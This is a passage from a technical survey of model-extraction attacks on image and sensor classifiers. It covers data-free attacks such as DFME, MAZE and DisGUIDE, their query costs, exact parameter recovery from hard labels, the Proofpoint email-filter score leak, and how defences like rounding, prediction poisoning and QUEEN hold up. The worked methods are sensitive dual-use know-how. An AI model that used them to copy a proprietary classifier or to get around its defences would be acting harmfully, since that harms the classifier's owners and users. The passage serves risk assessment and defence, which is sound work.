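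2. The attacker queries the victim classifier with this input and trains the substitute to give the same answer.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator so that the two models disagree more on its next inputs.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until the query budget runs out.

Where the two models disagree, the substitute still has something to learn, so the third step aims the queries at its gaps. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, write the contest as

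$$\min_{\hat f}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

where *L* measures how far the victim's answer *f* is from the substitute's answer *f̂*. Training the substitute lowers *L*, and training the generator raises it. Their attack, known as DFME, sums the absolute differences between the two models' raw scores. The victim returns only probabilities, but the attacker can recover the scores almost exactly by taking logarithms and subtracting their mean, because the raw scores average about zero.

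### What each extra direction costs

The third step is difficult because the attacker has to know how the disagreement changes when the input changes, and that depends on the victim's hidden parameters. The attacker can estimate it with finite differences. Suppose the disagreement is 0.8000 for one image and 0.8002 after a step of 0.001 in some direction. The slope in that direction is then 0.0002 / 0.001 = 0.2. Averaging over *m* random directions *u* gives an estimate of the gradient:

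$$\hat\nabla L(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here *ε* is the step size and *d* is the number of values in an input. The factor *d* makes up for the small part of the gradient that one direction captures. The attacker estimates the gradient for the image, which has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10, rather than for the generator's millions of parameters. Because the attacker owns the generator, they can calculate the rest without queries.

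Each estimate takes one query for the original image and one for every direction. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, give the cost of one round of training as

$$\text{queries per round}=B\,\big(N_G(m+1)+N_S\big)$$

where *B* is the number of images in a batch, and *N*<sub>G</sub> and *N*<sub>S</sub> are the numbers of training steps for the generator and the substitute. They used *B* = 128, *N*<sub>G</sub> = 1 and *N*<sub>S</sub> = 5, so every extra direction adds 128 queries to each round.

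| Directions | Queries per round | Share that trains the substitute | Left for the substitute out of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 896 | 71% | 14.3 million |
| **5** | 1,408 | 45% | 9.1 million |
| **10** | 2,048 | 31% | 6.3 million |
| **20** | 3,328 | 19% | 3.8 million |

Using more directions gives a better gradient estimate but leaves fewer queries for training the substitute. Truong and colleagues needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. One direction gives a very poor estimate, but it always points towards more disagreement. When they reversed it at random half the time, accuracy never passed 20%. But Kariyappa and colleagues found that ten directions worked better than one on CIFAR-10, so the best setting seems to depend on the rest of the attack.

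### From 20 million queries to 3 million

DFME was one of the first data-free attacks to copy a modern image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the victim was 95.5% accurate, and the substitute reached 88.1% after 20 million queries. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the substitute reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, one percentage point below the victim. These totals exclude the queries an attacker would need to tune the attack.

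Sending 20 million queries to a cloud service costs $30,000 at $1.50 per 1,000 requests, or takes 55 years at 1,000 free calls a day. On a device that needs 10 milliseconds per prediction, the same queries take a little over two days and cost almost nothing. The attack therefore matters most for a classifier that runs locally but whose file the attacker cannot read.

MAZE came out a few months before DFME and works in much the same way. Kariyappa and colleagues reported 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries, compared with 92.26% for the victim model. Truong and colleagues reached only 45.6% when they tried to reproduce the attack without the original code, which the MAZE team had declined to share. Later attacks also use MAZE's experience replay, in which the attacker stores earlier queries and answers and retrains the substitute on them. Replay requires no extra queries and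 raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

Both attacks need probabilities. If the victim returns only a hard label, a tiny step hardly ever changes the answer, and the estimated slope is nearly always zero. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoided this problem by training the generator without the victim. Their attack, DFMS-HL, rewards the generator for images that resemble a reference collection and that the substitute spreads evenly over the classes. If *α*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average probability that the substitute gives to class *k* in a batch, the attacker minimises

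$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\log\alpha_k$$

which is lowest when all classes are equally common. Without this term, the generator neglected some classes, and accuracy was about 6% lower. DFMS-HL used 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, where an earlier hard-label method had used 4 billion and produced a much worse copy.

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) again rewards disagreement, but between two substitutes. If their outputs for the same image differ, at least one must differ from the victim's. The attacker can find such images without querying the victim, because both substitutes run on the attacker's own computer. The attacker then trains both substitutes on the victim's response to each query.

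| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Victim's output | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DFME** | Soft labels | 20 million | 95.54% | 88.10% |
| **DisGUIDE** | Soft labels | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02% |
| **DFMS-HL, without photographs** | Hard labels | 8 million | 95.59% | 84.51% |
| **DisGUIDE** | Hard labels | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93% |

DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.1% with 3.13 million queries, 84% fewer than DFME used. The attack would cost about $4,700 at the same cloud price and would still take more than eight years at 1,000 calls a day.

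An attacker with no real inputs has no test set, so they can't measure how good the copy is or tell when to stop. This mattered little for DisGUIDE. With hard labels, its final accuracy was on average only one point below the best accuracy reached during the attack.

### Why the first queries teach so little

An untrained generator produces noise. The victim classifier wasn't trained on noise, so its outputs may have little to do with how it classifies photographs. The generator also can't improve quickly, because an untrained substitute disagrees with the victim on almost every input, so the disagreement gives little guidance about which inputs would be useful.

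How much accuracy an attacker loses by using synthetic data depends on the task. Kariyappa and colleagues trained substitute models on the victims' answers to pure noise. The substitutes were 10% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, and 18.61% accurate on 43 kinds of traffic sign, but 77.68% accurate on house numbers. Truong and colleagues, who got 84% on house numbers in a similar test, suspect that recognising digits is simple enough to learn even from random inputs. Noise queries can therefore be a risk to a simple classifier.

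These attacks make little progress with few queries. With DFME's own settings, one round takes 1,792 queries, so 5,000 queries allow fewer than three rounds. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, gave DFME, MAZE and DisGUIDE 5,000 hard-label queries each against a CIFAR-10 classifier, and none exceeded 13% accuracy. A strict query limit is therefore a good defence against an attacker who starts from noise.

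### Starting from a few real samples

Even 100 real images considerably reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In a variant called MAZE-PD, Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 random images from the victim's training data. They rewarded the generator for producing images that resembled these, as well as for causing disagreement between the victim and the clone. To reach 90% of the victim's accuracy, the attacker needed 10 million queries instead of 30 million on CIFAR-10, and 1.25 million instead of 30 million on traffic signs. On house numbers, the number of queries fell by only about half. These ratios are rough because the team tried seven query budgets.

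The older way to extend a small sample is to alter each real input. In the gradient method, the attacker shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the substitute's error. Another method, COLOR, which *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* uses as a baseline, moves each colour channel up or down at random. The altered images may stay too close to the originals. When Kariyappa and colleagues used the gradient method to enlarge a set of 100 images in six rounds, the substitute reached 25.11% on CIFAR-10 and 17.16% on house numbers, where noise had done far better.

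A generator can also produce samples that already have labels, so the attacker doesn't have to query the target to label them. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues tried this in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data* (2019), on the online service that sorts text into subjective and objective. They queried it with 100 tweets and represented each tweet by how often it contained each of 1,000 common words. Then they trained a conditional GAN, which takes a class as an extra input, to produce new word counts for either class. The table shows how often the substitute disagreed with the service.

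| Real tweets | Synthetic samples | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0 | 45.0% |
| **100** | 50 | 31.2% |
| **100** | 100 | 27.4% |
| **100** | 200 | 28.4% |
| **100** | 300 | 31.8% |
| **3,000** | 0 | 25.8% |

With 100 queries and 100 synthetic samples, the attacker did almost as well as with 3,000 queries. But the first substitute was unusually bad. The percentages imply that the service labeled 305 of the 500 test tweets subjective, so a program that always answered "subjective" would have disagreed with it on only 39%. In the team's 2018 study, a substitute trained on the same number of tweets had a disagreement rate below 39%. Part of the improvement in 2019 probably came from fixing a poor first substitute.

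The GAN never queries the service, so it also can't show how the service classifies tweets unlike the original 100. Some of its labels are wrong, which the team says is why more than 100 synthetic samples made the copy worse.

### Searching a pre-trained image generator

Attackers no longer have to train a generator from scratch, because they can use diffusion models that are already trained. These models turn noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses one called Stable Diffusion without changing it. The attack searches the model's latent space, the set of compressed representations from which it builds images. Each representation has 16,384 numbers, so the attack searches only a small random slice of the space.

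The attacker searches with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which point is most worth trying next. The search looks for images near a boundary between classes, where the victim's predictions are uncertain. Around each one, the attacker queries a set of slight variants to learn the shape of the boundary. The first query is already a recognisable image, so the attack doesn't have to start from noise.

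The table gives agreement with victims that returned hard labels. Knockoff Nets, the standard attack with proxy images, is there for comparison.

| Victim's task | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN** | DiMEx | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| | DFME | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| | Knockoff Nets | 45.2% | 68.4% | 91.2% |
| **CIFAR-100** | DiMEx | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |
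| | DFME | 5.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| | Knockoff Nets | 15.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

Agreement of 52.1% is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, but the substitute gives a different answer for almost half of the house numbers, which is too many for a usable copy. After 10,000 queries it still differs on nearly one in five, and after 100,000 queries DFME is ahead.

The comparison with DFME is hard to trust. Thesia and Suthar report that DFME reached 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, whereas its inventors needed 10 million queries and full probabilities to reach 85% accuracy. The victim models in the newer experiments started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference but hardly a factor of 100. The hard-label results for DiMEx are also puzzling, because the published algorithm looks for answers with high entropy,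 and an answer that names only one class always has an entropy of zero.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion more simply. They generated 200,000 images by prompting it with "a photo of a" and the name of each class, then trained a substitute on them with the class names as labels. This substitute was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before the first query and 81.5% accurate after 5,000 hard-label queries, compared with about 94% for the victim. (One passage of the paper gives 87% for the same budget.) Almost all of the substitute's accuracy therefore came from the image generator, and a competitor could have achieved it without querying the victim. Queries helped more when the victim returned probabilities, with accuracy reaching 88.8% after 5,000 queries. They also helped more on CIFAR-100, where 150,000 hard-label queries raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5%.

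The synthetic images helped more when the attacker's goal was to make the victim misclassify inputs. With 150,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, up to 70.8% of the adversarial examples succeeded, compared with at most 19.5% for DFME. The success rate peaked after about five passes over the synthetic images and then fell, although the substitute's accuracy kept rising.

### Whether "data-free" is the right name

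Researchers disagree about how much outside data a data-free attack may use. The reference collection for DFMS-HL can consist of 50,000 drawings of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. Sanyal and colleagues call this version data-free, but *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that even these shapes break "the truly data-free setting". That seems too strict for a risk assessment, since an attacker can easily write a program to draw them.

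Photographs from other datasets make a much larger difference. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the shapes with images from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.5% to 92.1%. Against a CIFAR-100 victim, CIFAR-10 photographs raised accuracy from 43.6% to 72.8%. The two datasets have a common origin, which helps. Photographs of house numbers gave 84.8% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the shapes.

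An attacker who uses a pre-trained generator still depends heavily on real data. Thesia and Suthar count an attack as data-free if the attacker has neither the victim's training data nor similar proxy data, and DiMEx meets that definition. But DiMEx uses Stable Diffusion, which can draw a cat only because it was trained on a great many real pictures, so the attacker is using a model trained on photographs in place of a collection of them.

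DisGUIDE shows that an attack can succeed without real images. Its generator starts untrained and produces images that look nothing like the victim's training data. The copied model still reached 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 10 million hard-label queries, compared with 77.7% for the victim. An owner who reads about a data-free attack should check whether its generator was pretrained on real images. If it was, the result applies only to classifiers whose inputs a public generator can imitate. If it started untrained, keeping the training data secret gives little protection against an attacker who can make millions of queries.

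### Industrial and medical sensors

An attack that works on classifiers of common photographs may not work on a vibration monitor or a heart-rhythm classifier. Stable Diffusion, for example, has no obvious way to produce a realistic recording from a turbine. Thesia and Suthar cite medical and industrial imaging as fields where attackers lack proxy data, but they tested DiMEx on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects.

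An untrained generator doesn't have this limitation, because it needs only the input format. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that data-free attacks have spread from images to recommender systems and text models. Some sensor classifiers also have very small inputs, which reduces the number of queries needed to measure the slope in every direction. The radio classifier described earlier takes ten power measurements, so an attacker could do this with 11 queries, compared with 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image.

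Direct evidence about sensors is scarce. *FlowGuard* (2026) treats data-free attacks as a threat to intrusion detectors in energy systems and proposes a way to detect such attacks. *Dagger* (2026) covers graph networks, which classify items by their links to other items. It describes an earlier GAN-style attack as unstable to train and needing a massive number of queries. Its own attack instead queries the victim with small pieces of a graph, and its query budget is 5% of the size of the victim's training graph.

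How the data look is also a poor guide to how many queries an attack will take. MAZE needed 1.25 million queries to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy on images of house numbers, but about 30 million on small grayscale images of clothing. The owner of a sensor classifier therefore can't assume that it is safe because its data are unusual, or that it is exposed because its inputs are simple.

The way inputs enter the classifier may matter more. If a cloud service accepts uploaded recordings, an attacker can send synthetic ones as fast as its rate limits allow. If the classifier takes input only from a physical sensor, the attacker has to reproduce each synthetic signal in front of the sensor, for example with a loudspeaker or a vibrating plate. At one signal per second, the 3.13 million queries that DisGUIDE needed on CIFAR-10 would take 36 days without a break, and DFME's 20 million would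 take more than seven months.

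## Judging how much limited or noisy outputs give away

The number of queries an attack needs depends on how much each answer reveals. Owners control this by choosing whether the classifier returns full probabilities, a few top scores or only a label, and whether to add errors on purpose. Returning less makes it far harder to recover the classifier's parameters, but makes much less difference to an attacker who only wants to train a substitute model.

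### Solving for the parameters of a simple classifier

Logistic regression is a common classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Reversing the conversion gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

The left side is the log-odds, which anyone who sees *p* can calculate. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and *d* + 1 queries are enough to find the *d* weights and *b*, as long as no equation follows from the others. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates the first exact recovery of this kind to 2016.

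Suppose a logistic regression classifier with two features returns probabilities of 0.500 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.119 at (0, 1). The log-odds are about 0, 1 and −2. The first gives the intercept, *b* = 0, and the other two give weights of 1 and −2, so an attacker can copy the classifier with three queries.

If the owner rounds the same answers to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, the copy's weights are about 0.85 and −2.20. At (2, 1), these errors make the copy return 0.38 and pick a class, although the real classifier returns 0.50, an even split between the two classes.

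An attacker who can choose inputs freely can remove the rounding error with more queries. The rounded answer changes from 0.5 to 0.6 where the unrounded probability is 0.55, and from 0.5 to 0.4 where it is 0.45. These probabilities correspond to log-odds of 0.201 and −0.201. The attacker varies the first feature, halving the search interval with each query, and finds that the answer changes at feature values of 0.201 and −0.201. The log-odds rise by 0.401 when the feature rises by 0.401, so the feature's weight is 1. Locating each change to within about 1/4,000 of the search interval takes 12 queries, so finding this weight takes about 24. Rounding increases the number of queries the attack needs but doesn't prevent it, unless the classifier accepts only coarse inputs such as whole numbers or categories.

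### How many queries each output format requires

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, distinguish five output formats: the label alone, the label with its probability, the top *k* labels with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw scores. The differences are easiest to see with a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per class. If it returns probabilities for two classes *i* and *j*, their ratio gives the equation

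$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i-w_j)\cdot x + (b_i-b_j)$$

With 20 features and 10 classes, the attacker has to find 9 × 21 = 189 numbers to reproduce every probability. The table compares the formats by counting equations.

| Output | What one query gives | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| **All probabilities and their gradients** | The whole classifier | 1 |
| **All probabilities, or raw scores** | An equation for every class difference | 21 |
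| **Top three probabilities** | Two equations from the ratios | At least 95 |
| **Label and its probability** | One equation, which is harder to solve | At least 189 |
| **Label only** | Which side of a boundary the input is on | About 2,300 |

With labels alone, the attacker has to search for points where the label changes. Two classes have equal scores at such a point, which gives one equation. The estimate of 2,300 queries assumes 188 such points at 12 queries each. The attacker can't learn the overall scale of the scores, however many queries they send, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant changes the probabilities but never the label. The copy can therefore make the same decisions as the original, but the attacker can't tell how confident the original is.

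The first row describes a classifier that explains its predictions. A common explanation is the gradient, which indicates how strongly each feature affected the result. For logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. In the two-feature example, the gradient at (0, 0) is (0.25, −0.5), and dividing by 0.25 gives both weights, 1 and −2, from a single query. Adding explanations can therefore cancel the protection gained by limiting queries.

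Explanations also help attackers who train on synthetic inputs. These attackers use most of their queries to estimate gradients, so an interface that returns gradients saves them those queries. With the MAZE attack's settings and ten directions per gradient estimate, one round of training would take 768 queries instead of 2,048 if the explanation covered every class. A coarse heat map or a short list of important features reveals less than an exact gradient, but an owner should count it as part of the output.

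### What labels are worth to an attacker who trains a copy

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from *K* classes carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. For ten classes that is 3.3 bits, so 5,000 labels carry at most about two kilobytes. Even that little information can be harmful. In the experiments with pre-trained networks described earlier, an attacker with 5,000 hard labels reached 94% fidelity, because the attacker only had to learn how the victim sorted features that the public network already recognised.

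Hiding all the scores lowers the substitute model's accuracy only slightly in ordinary attacks too. In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sent 50,000 proxy images to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92.74% accurate. Their substitute reached 87.42% accuracy when trained on the full probabilities and 83.78% when trained on the labels alone. Whether this 3.6-point drop protects the owner depends on how good a copy has to be to do damage.

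### Scores that leak by accident: the Proofpoint case

A product can reveal scores even if it has no prediction interface. The best-known example is Email Protection, an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database of software flaws, states that versions up to 8 September 2019 wrote the filter's scores into email headers. These are technical lines that mail programs normally hide. An attacker could collect the scores to build a "copy-cat" classifier, study it and write malicious emails that would get better scores.

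The flaw is well established. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, in the international catalogue of such flaws, links to Proofpoint's own advisories. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a publication date of 30 March 2020 and a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. But all three sources have the same short description, so they count as one account. That description doesn't give the number of emails needed or the accuracy of the copy, and it describes what an attacker could do but includes no report of a criminal doing it.

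The case is therefore good evidence that scores leak through places people don't usually think of as outputs, but it gives little evidence of how much damage a copy does. An assessor should look for scores in headers, log files, error messages and data that an app receives but doesn't display.

### How attackers recover a neural network's parameters

Attackers can recover the parameters of some neural networks exactly, even though they have no single equation to solve. This is possible because a ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space. The slope changes only where a unit's input crosses zero, which switches that unit on or off.

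Take a network that consists of one unit, *f*(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 6). Its slope is 0 below *x* = 3 and 2 above it. An attacker who sees raw scores can find this point by comparing an input with its neighbours on both sides:

$$f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)$$

At *x* = 5 with *δ* = 0.1, the result is 4.2 + 3.8 − 8 = 0, so the function is straight there. At *x* = 3 it is 0.2, so a unit switches there. In a larger network, some unit's input is zero at each such point. With enough points for one unit, the attacker can solve for its weights up to a constant factor, and must then find the sign of that factor, which determines which side of the switch is "on". Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can treat its outputs as the second layer's inputs and continue.

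With hard labels, the attacker can't see the slope. Carlini and colleagues got around this by using the boundary between two classes, which is flat within each linear region and usually bends where a unit switches. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by searching between two inputs with different labels, measures which way the boundary faces, and moves along it until it bends. The bend gives the same kind of information as a change in slope. The attacker collects many bends, works out which ones belong to the same unit, and solves for the weights as before.

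### How large a network these attacks can copy

The published figures make hard-label recovery look more advanced than it is. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to achieve it in theory, and its abstract mentions a network with 100,000 parameters. But according to Carlini and colleagues, the networks in that work had at most four hidden units, so nearly all the parameters must have been weights on the inputs.

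Carlini and colleagues then reported recovering 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units. Their program read slopes and switching points from inside the network instead of relying on labels alone, and they left out the time needed to sort the bends. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that sorting 100,000 bends by the original method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer. In a test with 2,000 bends, their own method took one minute instead of 847 hours.

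Depth is another obstacle. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that some units in trained networks are on for almost every input. The attacker can't locate the point where such a unit switches, but its weights affect every later layer, so leaving it out spoils the rest of the recovery. The number of queries needed to make the unit switch can grow exponentially with depth. Ito, Miura and Todo worked around the problem by inferring the missing weights from switches in the next layer.

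In September 2026 the same team demonstrated the whole attack on trained networks using only labels (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They attacked classifiers of digits and clothing with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Their main advance is a way to find the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without further queries. In a separate test on a network with hidden layers of 128 units, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right, while the older method got 337 right from the same bends.

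The table lists the attacks from 2026 that used labels alone.

| Victim | What the attack recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| **LeNet-5, a small image network** | Both convolutional layers, 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion |
| **Digits or clothing, four hidden layers of 16** | All 64 hidden units | 5.3 billion |
| **Digits or clothing, six hidden layers of 16** | 93 or 95 of 96 hidden units | 106 billion |

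The LeNet-5 result comes from Chen and colleagues, whose attack ran for 12.65 hours. The other two rows come from Ito and colleagues. Their networks have about 14,000 parameters each, compared with 193 million for the image classifier mentioned at the start. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, mostly because the attacker has to measure the direction of the boundary separately for each of the 784 pixels.

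At $1.50 per 1,000 requests, the three attacks would cost about $3 million, $8 million and $158 million. On a local device that takes 0.31 milliseconds per prediction, like the small radio classifier described earlier, the attack with 5.3 billion queries would take 19 days and the largest one just over a year. The attack would be slow on a device but still possible, whereas it would be impossible to hide in a cloud service. A thief who just wants a working digit classifier has little reason to use it, since pictures of clothing can be enough to copy one.

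The recovered networks agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not images of digits or clothing. Agreement on real images is probably also high, because the recovered weights were very close to the real ones. However, the attack leaves out units that are almost never active on noise, and these may be active on real images.

Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any real number as an input value, and that the target is a fully connected ReLU network that computes with high precision. Liu and colleagues have since removed the first assumption for convolutional networks. A convolutional filter looks at only a small patch of the image, so the weights recovered for one unit are zero everywhere else, and the pattern of zeros reveals the filter's size and spacing. Their method found the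 correct architecture for every network they tested, with both raw scores and hard labels.

These attacks still depend on the other conditions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and rules them out for its own larger models, which use 16-bit numbers. A service that accepts ordinary image files is also hard to attack this way, because each pixel has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can't take the tiny steps the search requires.

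Results from Biswas and colleagues suggest less progress on realistic tasks. They rebuilt two CIFAR-10 classifiers by combining partly recovered weights with training on labels. Even though their program could read gradients and some of the victims' parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs. An ordinary attack with proxy images does far better on the same task.

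Rounding scores does not reliably prevent parameter recovery, because attackers can recover parameters without any scores. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) makes this point and presents an attack on TraintoDefend, the only defence that researchers still believed was effective. TraintoDefend trains the units of a layer to have similar weights, so that an attacker can't tell which measurements belong to which unit. The new attack adapts how it sorts the measurements to account for this similarity. For now, the size of ordinary networks protects them better than any defence does.

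### Random noise and fixed noise

An owner can also return wrong answers on purpose. How much this helps depends on whether the errors change when the attacker repeats a query.

Suppose a classifier answers yes or no, and each answer is wrong with an independent probability of 0.2. An attacker who sends the same input five times and takes the majority is misled only if at least three answers are wrong:

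$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

The error rate falls from 20% to 5.8%, but the attacker has used five queries instead of one. Nine queries would lower it to 2.0%. Honest users who ask once still get a wrong answer one time in five, so random noise hurts them more than it hurts an attacker who repeats queries.

Fixed noise is the same every time for a given input. The owner can generate it from the input and a secret key. Repeating a query five times then returns the same answer each time, so the majority is no more reliable than the first answer. An attacker can try to get around this by sending slightly altered versions of each image and averaging the results. Chen and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind against eight defences in *QUEEN*. The better one beat ordinary training by at most 0.6 points, and did worse than ordinary training against most of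 the defences.

But fixed noise only stops an attacker from averaging out errors by repeating the same query. If the errors are unrelated to the content of the inputs, the attacker can send five different pictures of cats instead. Most of the answers will be "cat", and the substitute learns from the majority. Fixed errors harm the substitute more when they follow a pattern. For example, if the classifier always labels one kind of cat as a dog, the substitute learns to do the same. Honest users who submit that kind of cat also get the wrong answer every time.

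### Learning from noisy labels

Researchers have long had to train classifiers on incorrect labels, whether the errors come from human annotators or, as in the radio experiments, from where the data was collected. An attacker can use the same methods, many of which describe the errors with a noise transition matrix *T*, where *T*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability that an input of class *i* gets the label *j*.

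If the attacker knows *T*, they can correct for it during training. The substitute model predicts probabilities *f̂*<sub>*i*</sub> for the true classes, and the attacker converts them into predictions of the noisy label:

$$q_j = \sum_i \hat f_i(x)\,T_{ij}$$

The attacker then compares *q*, rather than *f̂*, with the labels received. Because the matrix accounts for the mistakes, the substitute can learn the true classes. With two classes and an error rate of 0.2, the formula is *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If 74% of the answers for a certain kind of input are "yes", then *p*, the true probability of "yes", is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

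This correction needs more data because the noise shrinks every difference in probability to 0.6 of its real size. Estimating a difference as accurately as without noise takes at least 1/0.6<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.8, times as many answers. At an error rate of 0.5 the answers contain no information, so they are useless to customers as well as attackers.

An attacker who doesn't know *T* has to estimate it. Wu, Fu and colleagues describe two ways to do this in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*. The attacker can take inputs that almost certainly belong to a particular class and count the labels they get, or adjust its estimate of *T* and the classifier together during training. Without any correction, a large network tends to memorise the wrong labels and do worse on new inputs, which is the effect noise-based defences rely on.

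### How the main defences alter outputs

**Rounding** removes decimal places. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.96 and 0.999 both become 1.0. A bank that ranks 10,000 payments by fraud score would get at most 11 different scores and couldn't tell which of the top payments to check first.

**Prediction poisoning** changes the probabilities a classifier returns to disrupt the training of a copy. A network learns by adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces its error. The owner calculates and returns the probabilities that would push those adjustments as far as possible from the correct direction. This takes extra computation for every query.

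**Adaptive misinformation** reserves false answers for suspicious inputs. The owner estimates how closely each query resembles the classifier's normal inputs. The weaker the resemblance, the more the owner mixes a second network's misleading output into the answer. Honest users who send unusual inputs also get misleading answers.

**ModelGuard** uses optimisation to choose altered probabilities that would cause the greatest error in a copied model, while limiting how far they may move from the real ones. In the version Chen and colleagues tested, the most likely class stayed the same.

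**QUEEN** keeps a record of what earlier queries have covered. The owner maps each query to a point in a plane, where typical inputs of a class lie close together, and measures how much of each class's central area the queries have explored. When the share passes a threshold, the owner starts returning probabilities that should make a copy worse. If *y* is the real output and *h* is the output the owner expects from the thief's copy, the copy normally learns from the difference *y* − *h*. Returning

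$$\tilde y = 2h - y$$

reverses that difference. If the real probability of a class is 0.9 and the expected copy gives 0.6, the owner returns 0.3. With only two classes, this changes the label. The owner can't see the thief's copy, so they train several copies of their own and average their outputs. Queries outside the central areas get distorted probabilities from the start.

**The noise transition matrix** that Wu and colleagues propose as a defence takes the least computation to run, since the owner only multiplies each output by a fixed matrix. Training a copy on the altered outputs is equivalent to learning from noisy labels, with some examples weighted more heavily than others. The owner chooses the matrix by simulating a thief and searching for the values that most harm the simulated copy without changing the top class.

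### How well they hold against a capable attacker

Chen and colleagues compared most of these defences on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The first two columns show the accuracy of copies they trained with 50,000 proxy images, using either the altered probabilities or only the labels. The third shows the accuracy of the best copy from any attack in the comparison, including recovery attacks, which use another model or a statistical estimate to turn altered probabilities back into likely originals.

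| Defence | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels | Best copy | Owner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 87.42% | 83.78% | 87.42% | 92.74% |
| **Rounding to one decimal** | 86.77% | 83.78% | 87.45% | 92.74% |
| **Prediction poisoning** | 84.58% | 83.78% | 87.24% | 92.74% |
| **Adaptive misinformation** | 83.17% | 82.11% | 86.93% | 90.15% |
| **ModelGuard** | 74.88% | 83.78% | 85.16% | 92.74% |
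| **QUEEN** | 10.00% | 81.17% | 84.24% | 90.01% |
| **Returning labels only** | 83.78% | 83.78% | 85.24% | 92.74% |

The first column overstates how well QUEEN works, because a thief whose copy does no better than guessing will notice and try something else. Ignoring the probabilities and keeping only the labels brings the copy back to 81.17%, and the best recovery attack brings it to 84.24%. Compared with no defence, QUEEN makes the best copy 3.2 points worse and the owner's classifier 2.7 points worse. For a service that answers a million requests a day, that 2.7-point loss means 27,000 more mistakes daily.

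Returning only labels makes the best copy 2.2 points worse and does not reduce the owner's accuracy. It is also simpler than every other defence in the table except rounding. If a defence leaves the label unchanged, the thief can always discard the probabilities and get 83.78% from the labels alone. Prediction poisoning and ModelGuard can therefore protect only the extra information in the probabilities.

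Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical lower limit on an attacker's error in reconstructing the original probabilities. The limit rises with the uncertainty that the altered output leaves about the real one. It is little reassurance here, because an attacker who has the right label doesn't need to reconstruct the probabilities.

Recovery attacks take considerable effort because the attacker has to train many models to imitate the defence. The attacker also has to know or guess which defence the owner uses. A casual thief may not bother, so the first column is the relevant one for that kind of attacker.

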